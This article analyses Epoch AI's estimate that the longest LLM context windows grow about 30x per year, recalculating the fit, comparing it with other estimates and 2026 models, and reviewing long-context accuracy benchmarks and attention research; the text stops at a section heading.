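# Epoch AI's estimate that the longest LLM context windows grow about 30x per year

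## Context windows and how Epoch AI calculated the growth rate

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens its developer says it accepts in one query. The user's question, any attached documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the developer's standing instructions must all fit within that limit.

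As a rule of thumb, a token is roughly four characters of English, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026). Epoch AI counts 4/3 tokens per word, so 75 words make about 100 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same ratio and puts *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000. The first Harry Potter book has about 100,000 tokens, so a window of one million would hold ten copies, according to Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference*. A million tokens is also between 1,500 and 3,000 pages of text, or about 100,000 lines of computer code.

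When input exceeds the context window, some systems return an error, while others drop the earliest text without telling the user. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* warns that a researcher who uploads dozens of interview transcripts can then get an analysis of only some of them. The limit for the same model can also differ between services. Belcak and colleagues distinguish the window that a model's design and training allow from the maximum that a particular service offers, which may be smaller.

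### The claim

In mid-2025 Epoch AI reported that the longest context windows had grown by about 30x per year since mid-2023. The newest model in its data came out on 5 June 2025, so the analysis dates from that month at the earliest. Epoch AI published it as a Data Insight, its format for short, self-contained findings about AI trends. Epoch AI also gave a much rougher estimate of how much input the models can use well.

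A context window growing 30x per year would go from 100,000 tokens to 3 million after one year and 90 million after two.

### From 123 models to 38

Epoch took the window lengths from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the release dates from its own database. The combined data covered 123 models, from Google's PaLM 2-M (17 May 2023) to a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (5 June 2025). Each version of a model has its own row, so GPT-4 appears twice on 13 June 2023, with windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

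The dates are therefore for specific versions, and some are later than the model's first release. Epoch's table dates GPT-4 Turbo to 9 April 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24 May 2024. A timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists them by first release, in November 2023 and February 2024. It also lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with one million tokens at first release, while Epoch lists two million.

Most of the 123 models were not designed to have an especially long window, so Epoch used a top-10 rule to identify those at the frontier. This left 38 models whose windows were among the 10 longest in the dataset when each was released.

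The first ten models in the data pass automatically because there are not yet ten others to compare them with. Meta's Llama 2-70B therefore counts as a frontier model in July 2023, with a window of just 4,000 tokens. The first model to fail is DeepSeek LLM 67B, also with 4,000 tokens, on 29 November 2023. After that, the window needed to qualify grew longer. Mistral Large qualified with 32,000 tokens on 26 February 2024, but DBRX failed with the same length a month later. GPT-4o qualified with 130,000 tokens in May 2024, and Qwen2-72B failed with 130,000 in June.

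Those last cases are ties, and the markings in Epoch's table show that ties went to the earlier model. This matters most in 2025. By 5 February of that year, ten models in the dataset had windows of a million tokens or more, so a new model needed more than a million to qualify. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 10 million, was the only later model that did, while twelve later entries with about a million tokens, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, did not. The 2025 trend after early February is therefore based on one model.

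### Fitting the line

Epoch then made a log-linear fit, which is the best straight line through the logarithm of window length plotted against release date. It used the logarithm because the windows differ so much in size. The average length is about 690,000 tokens, although 27 of the 38 models have 260,000 or fewer, because a few very large values dominate the sum. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 4,000 to 40,000 tokens is as big as the step from 1 million to 10 million. A straight line on that scale means that window length grows by the same factor every year.

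In symbols, with *t* in years, the line is

log₁₀(window) = *a* + *b* × *t*

and the growth factor, the number by which the window multiplies in a year, is 10 to the power *b*. The time it takes to double, in months, is 12 × 0.301 / *b*, where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. A growth factor of 30 corresponds to a slope *b* of 1.477, which gives a doubling time of 2.4 months.

Epoch reports three results from this fit:

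| Result | Value | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 30x per year | 2.4 months |
| 90% bootstrap interval, low end | 10x per year | 3.6 months |
| 90% bootstrap interval, high end | 50x per year | 2.1 months |
| R² | 0.76 | – |

R² measures how closely the points fit the line, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (every point on the line). A value of 0.76 means that release date accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of window length among the 38 models. That is a reasonably tight fit for data of this kind, but it is not evidence that the trend will continue, and it applies only to models that passed the top-10 rule.

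The bootstrap interval measures how much the growth factor depends on which models happened to be in the sample. Epoch drew models at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appeared more than once in the new sample and others were missing. It then fitted the line again. Epoch did this 1,000 times, and the middle 90% of the resulting growth factors ran from 10x to 50x.

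The two ends of that range diverge quickly, even though their doubling times, 3.6 months for 10x per year and 2.1 months for 50x, look fairly close. After two years, the window would be 100 times longer at the lower rate and 2,500 times longer at the higher one. Any projection of the trend therefore needs to include the interval as well as the central estimate.

The interval is probably too narrow. Resampling treats each model as independent evidence, but many of the models are closely related. Eleven of the 38 have windows of a million tokens or more, and nine of those are versions of Google's Gemini, so much of the upper right of the graph reflects one company's decision to offer very long windows. The interval also doesn't account for choices made before the fit, such as counting the top 10 rather than the top 5.

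### Recalculating the fit

Epoch marks the 38 frontier models in its table, so anyone can repeat the main calculation. We calculated the figures below by hand from those rows.

The average release date of the 38 models is 26 March 2024, and the average base-10 logarithm of their context windows is 5.099, which corresponds to about 125,500 tokens. A line fitted by least squares, the standard method, always passes through the point given by these two averages, so only its slope remains to be calculated.

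The slope calculation multiplies the difference between each model's date and the average date, in days, by the difference between the logarithm of its context window and 5.099. These products add up to 5,522. The squared date differences add up to about 1,432,000. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.003855 per day, or 1.408 per year. Since 10 to the power 1.408 is 25.6, this corresponds to growth of 25.6x per year. R² is 0.76, the same as Epoch's.

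The recalculated growth factor is therefore about 26x per year, with a doubling time of 2.6 months. Epoch most likely rounded to one significant figure, which turns 26x into 30x. The ends of its interval are also round numbers. Applying the standard formula for a slope's uncertainty to the same rows gives a 90% range of about 15x to 42x, somewhat narrower than the bootstrap range.

The difference between 26x and 30x is small compared with either range, but it grows when compounded. Over two years, 25.6x annual growth gives a factor of about 655, compared with 900 for 30x.

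### What the line follows

The recalculated line starts at about 7,700 tokens on 17 May 2023 and reaches about 3.5 million on 5 April 2025, the release date of the last model included. A selection of models shows how far individual windows lie from the line.

| Model | Release date in Epoch's table | Stated window (tokens) | Line on that date (tokens) | Window as a multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
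| PaLM 2-M | 17 May 2023 | 8,000 | 7,700 | 1.0 |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 100,000 | 12,500 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 18 July 2023 | 4,000 | 13,300 | 0.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 200,000 | 40,800 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 32,000 | 96,500 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 2,000,000 | 211,000 | 9.5 |
| Codestral | 13 January 2025 | 260,000 | 1,680,000 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 2,000,000 | 2,060,000 | 1.0 |
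| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 3,480,000 | 2.9 |

The line follows the average, on a logarithmic scale, of the models entering the top 10, rather than the longest window available at each moment. The record holders of 2023 and 2024 are far above it. When Anthropic released Claude 2, its 100,000-token window was eight times the line's value, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was more than nine times the line's value. The average can rise quickly while the record stays the same, because other developers are catching up. Between 24 May 2024 and 5 April 2025, the longest window in the dataset stayed at 2 million tokens, while the line rose from about 211,000 to 3.5 million.

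Readers could easily take Epoch AI's headline phrase, "the longest LLM context windows", to mean the record length. In a later essay, Epoch AI summarizes the result as "context lengths have been growing at 30× per year", omitting both the restriction to the longest windows and the interval. The fit excluded most of the 123 models, so the figure is not a growth rate for LLMs in general.

Epoch AI also uses each developer's published maximum, whether or not anyone has shown that the model works well at that length. It counts Llama 4 Scout at 10 million tokens, even though on Epoch's second measure the model's accuracy drops to 80% at an input length of only 464 tokens. A published maximum can also be lower than what the developer has built. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that took 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, held it back because of the cost. The fit uses 2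 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

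## Checking the figure against other choices, other estimates and later models

The growth rate changes little when the rule for selecting models changes, and a great deal when the period changes. Refitting the line to Epoch AI's own rows gives these results:

| Change to the fit | Models | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 26x |
| Leave out the first nine models | 29 | 27x |
| Count the top 5 instead of the top 10 | 22 | 33x |
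| Leave out Llama 4 Scout | 37 | 23x |
| Date GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro by first release | 38 | 23x |
| Use only models up to 13 May 2024 | 25 | 14x |
| Use only models from 23 May 2024 | 13 | 3.4x |
| Use only models from 23 May 2024, without Llama 4 Scout | 12 | 1.3x |

The first ten models entered the top 10 automatically, but the tenth, Claude 2.1, had the longest window up to then and would have qualified anyway. Leaving out the other nine removes every model that might have qualified only because the dataset was nearly empty. The remaining 29 models give almost the same growth rate.

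The last three rows of the table are a more serious problem for the estimate. Gemini 1.5 Flash entered the data on 23 May 2024 with a million tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a day later with two million. Growth was 14x per year before 23 May and 3.4x after it, both well below the 26x for the whole period, because the whole-period figure also includes the jump between the two groups. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the 25 earlier models have about 39,000 tokens and the 13 later ones about 1.2 million, thirty times as many, although the groups' average dates are only eleven months apart. About three quarters of the overall slope comes from this gap, so the straight-line fit shows steady growth where there was largely a single step.

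The 3.4x figure is very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 90% range from 0.6x, which would mean shrinking windows, to 19x. The figure also depends heavily on the starting date. Growth in the later period is 14x per year without the two Gemini models from May, and 6x if the period starts in September 2024. Thirteen models over less than a year can't establish a new rate, but they provide little evidence of 30x growth after the jump to a million tokens.

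### Growth between record holders

The figure can also be checked by tracking only the longest window, without the fitted line. The longest window grew from 100,000 tokens with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 2 million with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, a rate of 31x per year. It then grew 6.4x per year to reach 10 million with Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Over the whole period, growth was 14x per year.

These rates depend on a few dates. If Gemini 1.5 Pro is dated to its first release in February 2024, with one million tokens, the record grew 47x per year up to that model and 7.6x per year from there to Llama 4 Scout.

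The start of the period is a bigger problem. In Epoch AI's table, the record rises from 8,000 tokens on 17 May 2023 to 100,000 on 11 July. But Anthropic had announced a 100,000-token version of its first Claude model on 11 May, six days before the table begins. If the period starts with that announcement, growth up to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million tokens falls from 31x to 18x per year. Adding the missing model to the 38 in the main fit lowers the result from 26x to 21x, which is a large effect for one model but still inside Epoch AI's interval of 10x to 50x.

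### Other estimates

Other writers who have estimated the growth of context windows all found much lower rates than Epoch AI did. Some of their arithmetic needs correcting before the rates can be compared.

Rickard (2023), in *The Context Length Observation*, looked at OpenAI's models from GPT-1 in 2018, with 512 tokens, to GPT-4 in November 2023, with up to 128,000. He wrote that context length had doubled every year on average, but five annual doublings would have raised 512 tokens only to about 16,000. The actual increase was 250-fold, or about 2.8x per year counting from GPT-1's release in June 2018. Rickard then proposed a rule modelled on Moore's law, under which the maximum would double every two years, or grow about 1.4x per year, half the rate in his figures.

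His list also shows that growth was uneven. The window doubled each year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then took two years to double again. During 2023, GPT-4's window grew almost sixteenfold from 8,192 tokens.

*The Cognitive Divergence* covers a longer period, from the original transformer's 512 tokens in 2017 to the 2 million of xAI's Grok 4.20 in 2026, using one leading model for each year. It reports an exponential growth parameter of 0.59 per year, or 1.8x per year, with a doubling time of 14 months. This rate doesn't match its data. Growing from 512 tokens at 1.8x per year for nine years gives about 104,000 tokens, a twentieth of Grok 4.20's window. The two endpoints imply 2.5x per year, and an ordinary log-linear fit to the ten yearly values gives about 2.9x.

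The yearly comparison also leaves out Llama 4 Scout, which the paper's timeline includes, and uses GPT-4.1, with one million tokens, for 2025. With Llama 4 Scout instead, growth from 2017 to 2025 would be about 3.4x per year.

Two more recent estimates are informal remarks in Latent Space's *Context Drought* (March 2026). The article puts growth at "just under 1 order of magnitude" in two years, which implies slightly less than 3.2x per year. It also describes windows as having been stuck at a million tokens for those two years. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what leading models typically offered and the second is about the longest window in common use. Leading models typically offered 128,000 or 200,000 tokens in early 2024, so reaching a million is an increase of five to eight times.

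AI Central's *The million token models* puts much the same change at tenfold in roughly eighteen months, which would be 4.6x per year. But it measures from early 2024, when 128,000 tokens was exceptional, to early 2026, when several leading models reached a million. That is closer to an eightfold increase over two years, or about 2.8x per year.

| Estimate | Models compared | Period | Stated growth | Rate per year from the figures given |
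|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickard | OpenAI's models | 2018 to November 2023 | Doubling every year | 2.8x |
| *The Cognitive Divergence* | One leading model per year | 2017 to 2026 | 1.8x per year | 2.5x to 2.9x |
| Latent Space | Leading models | Early 2024 to March 2026 | Just under 10x in two years | Just under 3.2x |
| AI Central | Leading models | Early 2024 to early 2026 | 10x in about 18 months | 2.8x |
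| Epoch AI | New entrants to the top 10 | May 2023 to April 2025 | 30x per year | 26x |

The estimates disagree mostly because they cover different periods, as the yearly values in *The Cognitive Divergence* show. From 2017 to 2022, those values rise by 1.7x per year, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. In the next two years they rise by 11x per year, to a million. From 2024 to 2026 they double, which is 1.4x per year. Epoch AI's data begin in the middle of the fast phase and end about a year after it. The estimates that cover longer periods average that phase with slow years on both sides, and the two informal estimates begin near its end.

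The rest of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. When companies catch up with the leader, they raise Epoch AI's line but not a series that includes only one leading model per year. The other estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's result for mid-2023 to early 2025, but they contradict the idea that 30x per year is the usual pace of growth.

### The extrapolation to December 2026

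Twenty months of newer releases now provide a direct test. Continuing Epoch AI's line from its midpoint, about 125,000 tokens on 26 March 2024, to 5 December 2026, a little under 2.7 years, gives these values:

| Growth per year | Implied window (tokens) | Multiple of 1 million | Multiple of Llama 4 Scout's 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x (low end of the interval) | 62 million | 62 | 6 |
| 26x (recalculated) | 780 million | 780 | 78 |
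| 30x (as published) | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 120 |
| 50x (high end of the interval) | 4.7 billion | 4,700 | 470 |

The context windows of the leading models in late 2026 are far below these values. *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, by the AI vendor Morph, lists one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's V4.1, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

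*谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives Gemini 4 Argon a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. The user's input, the model's reasoning and its answer all share that total, so a long answer leaves less room for input. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and *Gemini 4 Neon* (TrustList, 2026), a software directory entry, also lists one million tokens for that model, citing Google's developer documentation. For an earlier model, the model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a limit of "up to 1M".

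A few models go further:

| Model | Stated window (tokens) | Share of the 62 million implied by 10x growth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 1.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.05 million | 1.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 million | 3% |
| SubQ Savant | 4 million | 6% |
| Fern 0.1 | 10 million | 16% |

Fern 0.1 only equals the record that Llama 4 Scout set in April 2025. Epoch AI's trend line, extended at the recalculated rate, passed 10 million tokens in early August 2025. The record has grown 3.9x per year, from Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to 10 million in December 2026.

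The comparison favors the extrapolation because the line follows the average new entrant. The line's 1.2 billion tokens would be a typical context length for a new frontier model, and the record could be higher. Most of the leading models of 2026 would not enter the fit, because a one-million-token window has been too short to pass the top-10 rule since February 2025.

Grok 4.20 would pass when compared with the models in that data. Adding it alone to the original 38 models, with a release date in mid-February 2026, lowers the fitted growth rate from 26x to about 17x per year. A proper update would need to include every model released since June 2025.

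#### Whether a 120-million-token memory counts

0GM-2.0 has a memory of 120 million tokens, about twice what 10x growth implies for December 2026. If that memory were a context window, the record would have passed the low end of the extrapolation.

A system's memory can be much larger than its model's context window. The system can store a large body of text outside the model, search it when a question arrives and pass on only the passages that seem relevant. The context window covers only the text the model receives, so attaching a searchable archive of a billion tokens to a model with a 100,000-token window would leave the window at 100,000 tokens.

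So the 120 million tokens count as a context window only if the model takes in the whole memory for a single query. Without evidence that 0GM-2.0 does this, its figure should not be compared with the windows in Epoch AI's data. Even including it would leave the average entrant far below the extrapolated 62 million tokens, because the next longest window is 10 million.

### A forecast that windows would stop growing

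At the end of 2025, in the *Understanding AI* newsletter article *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, the journalist Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that the context windows of frontier models would stay around one million tokens through 2026. Growth had already slowed by then. Anthropic's default was still 200,000 tokens, the same as Claude 2.1's, although it offered a million in a test version of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 400,000, less than the older GPT-4.1, and Google had gone from two million back to one million. Williams expected cost to keep general-purpose models near a million but said some programming models might have more.

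With less than four weeks of the year left, the forecast has held for the main models of all three companies, though Anthropic made a million tokens generally available in March 2026 and OpenAI also moved up to about a million. The geometric mean of the three companies' windows rose by about 2.4x during the year, while the longest of the three hardly changed. Shorter windows catching up with longer ones also contributed to Epoch AI's trend in 2024, but these companies have little catching up left to do now that all three offer about a million tokens. Latent Space has bet that windows will not rise meaningfully above a million before March 2028.

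Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised its estimate. The original page still gave 30x per year on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's dashboard of current trends, *Trends in AI* (2026), has no figure for context windows in its 5 November update. None of the ten newest entries in *Data Insights*, published between 18 September and 3 December, covers context windows.

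## How much of the window models can use

Most leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens, but they differ widely in how accurately they answer questions about an input that long. Epoch AI's second estimate tracks this ability using the 80% accuracy input length, the length at which a model's accuracy on two benchmarks would fall to 80%. In mid-2025 this length was growing much faster than context windows, but the data allowed only a very rough estimate of the rate.

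### From test scores to a length

The first benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, measures how well a model understands a story, using texts of up to 192,000 tokens. The second, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), measures retrieval. The model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the second. Testers call the similar passages needles, so a model in the two-needle version must tell the right passage from one distractor, while the eight-needle version has seven distractors. Epoch AI used the two-needle version because it had the most data and spread the models' scores more widely.

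For each model on each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy, in percent, against the logarithm of input length:

accuracy = *c* − *d* × log₁₀(length)

Here *d* is how many percentage points the model loses each time the input becomes ten times longer. The line crosses 80% at a length of 10^((*c* − 80) / *d*).

Suppose a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 75% at 100,000. It loses 10 points per tenfold increase in length, so its accuracy falls to 80% at about 32,000 tokens. If its accuracy were five points higher at every length, it would fall to 80% at 100,000 tokens instead. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore more than triple the measured length, and the effect is even larger for a model whose accuracy declines more slowly.

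The lines fit fairly well, with an average R² of 0.79. Epoch AI discarded models whose lines crossed 80% at fewer than 50 tokens, because they could not do the task even on short inputs.

Missing scores were a bigger problem. Of the 56 models, 37 had results on Fiction.liveBench and 49 on MRCR, but only 30 had both. For the other 26, Epoch AI estimated the missing length from the model's result on the other benchmark, using the relation between the two among models that had both. In those models, the result on one benchmark only weakly predicts the result on the other (R² of 0.37).

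The last step for each model was to average its two lengths. If this was an ordinary average, the larger length dominates. For example, a model with lengths of 2,000 and 200,000 tokens would average 101,000, even though it falls below 80% on one of the tests at 2,000 tokens.

### Growth of 3,000x per year

Epoch AI then applied the same top-10 rule and log-linear fit it had used for context windows, and estimated growth of 3,000x per year, with an R² of 0.59 and a 90% bootstrap interval from 200x to 20,000x. Across that interval, 1,000 tokens would grow in a year to between 200,000 and 20 million.

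Refitting the trend to the 30 models marked as frontier in the table gives about 2,900x per year and the same R². The rate depends heavily on which models are included. It falls to about 1,500x without the last model, Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025, and rises to about 11,000x without the first nine, which entered the top 10 when it was nearly empty. All 30 models came out within 254 days, so an annual rate extends the trend beyond the data.

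In the summary at the top of its page, Epoch AI uses a different number, stating that the input length at which top models reach 80% accuracy had risen "by over 250x in the past 9 months". Epoch AI does not show how it calculated this figure, but it probably comes from the fitted line, which rises by about 260x over those 254 days. The best result rose by only half as much, about 128x, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

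Even the 128x increase depends on the final model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The record had reached 141,892 tokens by 20 May 2025, 21 times its starting value, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it another sixfold 16 days later.

Growth this fast could not have lasted, because a model cannot use more input than it accepts. The fitted line was at about 71,000 tokens on 5 June 2025. At that rate it would have passed a million, the usual window of leading models, in early October 2025, and would reach about 11 billion in December 2026. The 3,000x figure is best read as how fast the length of input models could use was approaching the length they already accepted.

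### Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A long window was no guarantee of a long 80% accuracy input length:

| Model | Release date | Window (tokens) | 80% accuracy input length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| Qwen Turbo | 1 November 2024 | 1,000,000 | 57 | 0.006% |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 | 10% |
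| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout reached 80% accuracy only on inputs of up to 464 tokens, or about 350 words. OpenAI's o3 reached it on inputs about 270 times longer, with a window one-fiftieth the size of Scout's. Scout may still get many answers right on longer inputs, since accuracy falls gradually and 80% is only one possible threshold. But the results don't support treating its 10-million-token window as usable at 80% accuracy.

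Meta's own tests of Scout did not establish how much of its context window the model can use. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), Meta had reported two long-context tests for the model. In MTOB, the model translates a little-known language with the help of a grammar book. In the "needle in a haystack" test, it only has to find one planted sentence in a long text.

The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 876,930 tokens, is longer than the tests could directly support. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, and MRCR cannot go beyond the model's window of about a million. If both lines crossed 80% within those limits, the average of the two crossings would be at most about 620,000 tokens. At least one line must therefore cross 80% at a length where nobody had tested the model. Epoch AI acknowledges that such extrapolations are less reliable.

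Results for closely related entries also differ greatly. Two entries for the 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro have lengths of 122,505 and 13,643 tokens. The 20 May version of Gemini 2.5 Flash has a length of 18,442 tokens in one entry and 141,892 in another marked "8k", which probably means the model could use 8,000 tokens to reason before answering. The measure therefore reflects test settings and filled-in values as well as differences between models.

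### Eight needles and newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro does much worse when the retrieval task is harder. With eight needles, it scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of its 876,930 tokens, according to Epoch AI. On Google's own test, it scored 58.0% at up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% at a million, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, copied the same two scores from Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

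Eight needles have since become the usual setting for developers' reports, and scores near a million tokens have risen sharply:

| Model | Score reported | Input length (tokens) | Eight-needle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 million | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
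| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 1 million | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the newer model. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, where GPT-5.4 had scored 57.5% six months earlier. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of AI's ongoing challenges.

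In June 2025, the best model on Epoch AI's measure scored above 80% with eight needles only at 8,000 tokens. Fifteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored well above 80% beyond 512,000 tokens, at least a sixtyfold increase in length. The increase could be larger, but GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is still so high near the end of its window that the test cannot measure where it would fall to 80%.

Smaller differences in the table mean little. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three published eight-needle scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens, 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%, from testers who used different reasoning settings and ways of averaging. Google and OpenAI also maintain separate versions of MRCR. Context Arena, the outside tester that supplied Epoch AI's MRCR data, measured 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, close to Google's 26.3%.

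A model can also score well at a shorter length and much worse at a longer one. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.8% at 128,000 tokens but 54.0% at a million. Its successor scored 97.0% at 128,000, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives no score at a million.

Other tasks are harder than finding a passage. In Graphwalks, the input is a list of links in a network, and the model must trace connections through it. According to Agentpedia, a website reporting on Anthropic's June 2026 results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to search outward from a starting point. On an easier task, finding the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 40 on the search task and about 71 on the easier one at that length.

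Scores on some tests barely fall as the input gets longer. On LongBench Pro, a set of tasks on long documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. The same model scored 58.0% on Google's eight-needle test at 128,000 tokens or fewer. A single usable length for a model therefore makes sense only for a given task and level of accuracy.

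### Why accuracy falls

In Graphwalks a longer input also means a larger network, so a lower score may reflect a harder problem. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the task the same and adding irrelevant text. Chroma, which makes software for document retrieval, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In the main experiments, each model had to find a sentence planted in collections of essays or research papers, with eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence.

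One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The planted sentence gave the answer, and the researchers added up to four distractors, such as advice from a professor or the classmate's worst advice. They also wrote answers that were less and less similar in meaning to the question, which made them harder to find by simple matching.

Accuracy fell as the input got longer in all the experiments. It fell faster when the answer resembled the question less, even though the stronger models could find the same answers in short inputs. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, though some distractors lowered it much more than others. The answer's position made no notable difference, but shuffling the sentences of the irrelevant text around it affected results.

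Chroma's experiments show that longer inputs can worsen a model's answers even when the question stays the same, but they predate the large gains of 2026. They also don't establish whether the number of tokens or their content causes the decline. Liu (2026) tested this directly on five small open models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*.

Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code at the end. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral text or other statements in the same form, some of which gave a different code for the same word. One model's accuracy stayed at 96–100% with neutral text, even at 32,000 tokens, but fell to 11–21% with competing statements at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

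Liu's explanation is based on attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share going to the evidence is

*a* = e^*s* / (e^*s* + sum of e^*sⱼ*)

where *s* is the score of the evidence and the *sⱼ* are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and unrelated tokens score 0. With a thousand unrelated tokens, the evidence keeps 96% of the attention. Adding a single rival that also scores 10 cuts this to 49%.

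Liu measured the evidence's share in 126,473 trials. The logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length explained 2% to 8%. This fits the results on MRCR, where the extra needles are distractors of the same kind and increasing the number of needles from two to eight makes the task much harder.

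An earlier study by Du and colleagues had suggested that length itself lowers accuracy. They hid the added tokens from the model's attention but kept the gap in token positions, and accuracy still fell. Liu reproduced that loss, then found that hiding neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points in the retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all. The unfamiliar gap, rather than the length, may therefore have caused much of the earlier result. Results could still differ for reasoning tasks, since blank padding lowered one model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 59% to 36%.

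Liu found a correlation between attention and accuracy but did not change the attention shares to see whether accuracy changed too. The retrieval models were tiny by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the inputs were no longer than 32,000 tokens. Neutral text might matter more at a million tokens. In the example above, a million unrelated tokens would leave the evidence with only 2% of the attention unless the model scored it further above the rest.

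## Whether context windows can keep growing

The best models of late 2026 retrieve passages accurately almost to the end of a million-token window, so poor recall no longer explains why most windows stop there. Better explanations are that longer inputs take more computation to read and more memory to store, and that most requests use far less than a million tokens.

### What longer windows would allow

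Epoch AI argued for much longer windows in its essay on long-context inference (running a trained model on long inputs). The essay refers to GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later. Its main argument is that longer windows could allow continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. Current models retain little from one conversation to the next. A model whose window held months of work could learn from its earlier mistakes, because the record would still be in its input.

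The essay estimates how much work a window could hold if an AI system recorded its screen. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens each, a million tokens would hold about half an hour of recording, and 10 million about six hours. Ten billion would hold about eight months of continuous recording, or almost 700 eight-hour working days. Text takes much less space. Epoch AI estimates that a person's reading and thinking amount to roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

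Epoch AI wrote that all this could happen "very soon" even if windows grew at a fraction of 30x per year. How soon depends on the fraction. Starting from a million tokens, the waiting times in years are:

| Growth per year | 10 million tokens (six hours of screen recording) | 35 million tokens (a year of text) | 10 billion tokens (eight months of screen recording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30x | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
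| 10x | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

A year of text is only a few years away even at 3x. Long screen recordings are not.

The essay's second argument is about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. A longer window allows longer attempts, and some tasks, such as choosing a research direction, give no clear feedback for months. But experiments that take weeks slow down the search for better methods. The essay quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who considers this delay the strongest argument that AI progress will take a long time. Cost is the other limit the essay names, and it is why Google held back the 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

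### The cost of dense attention

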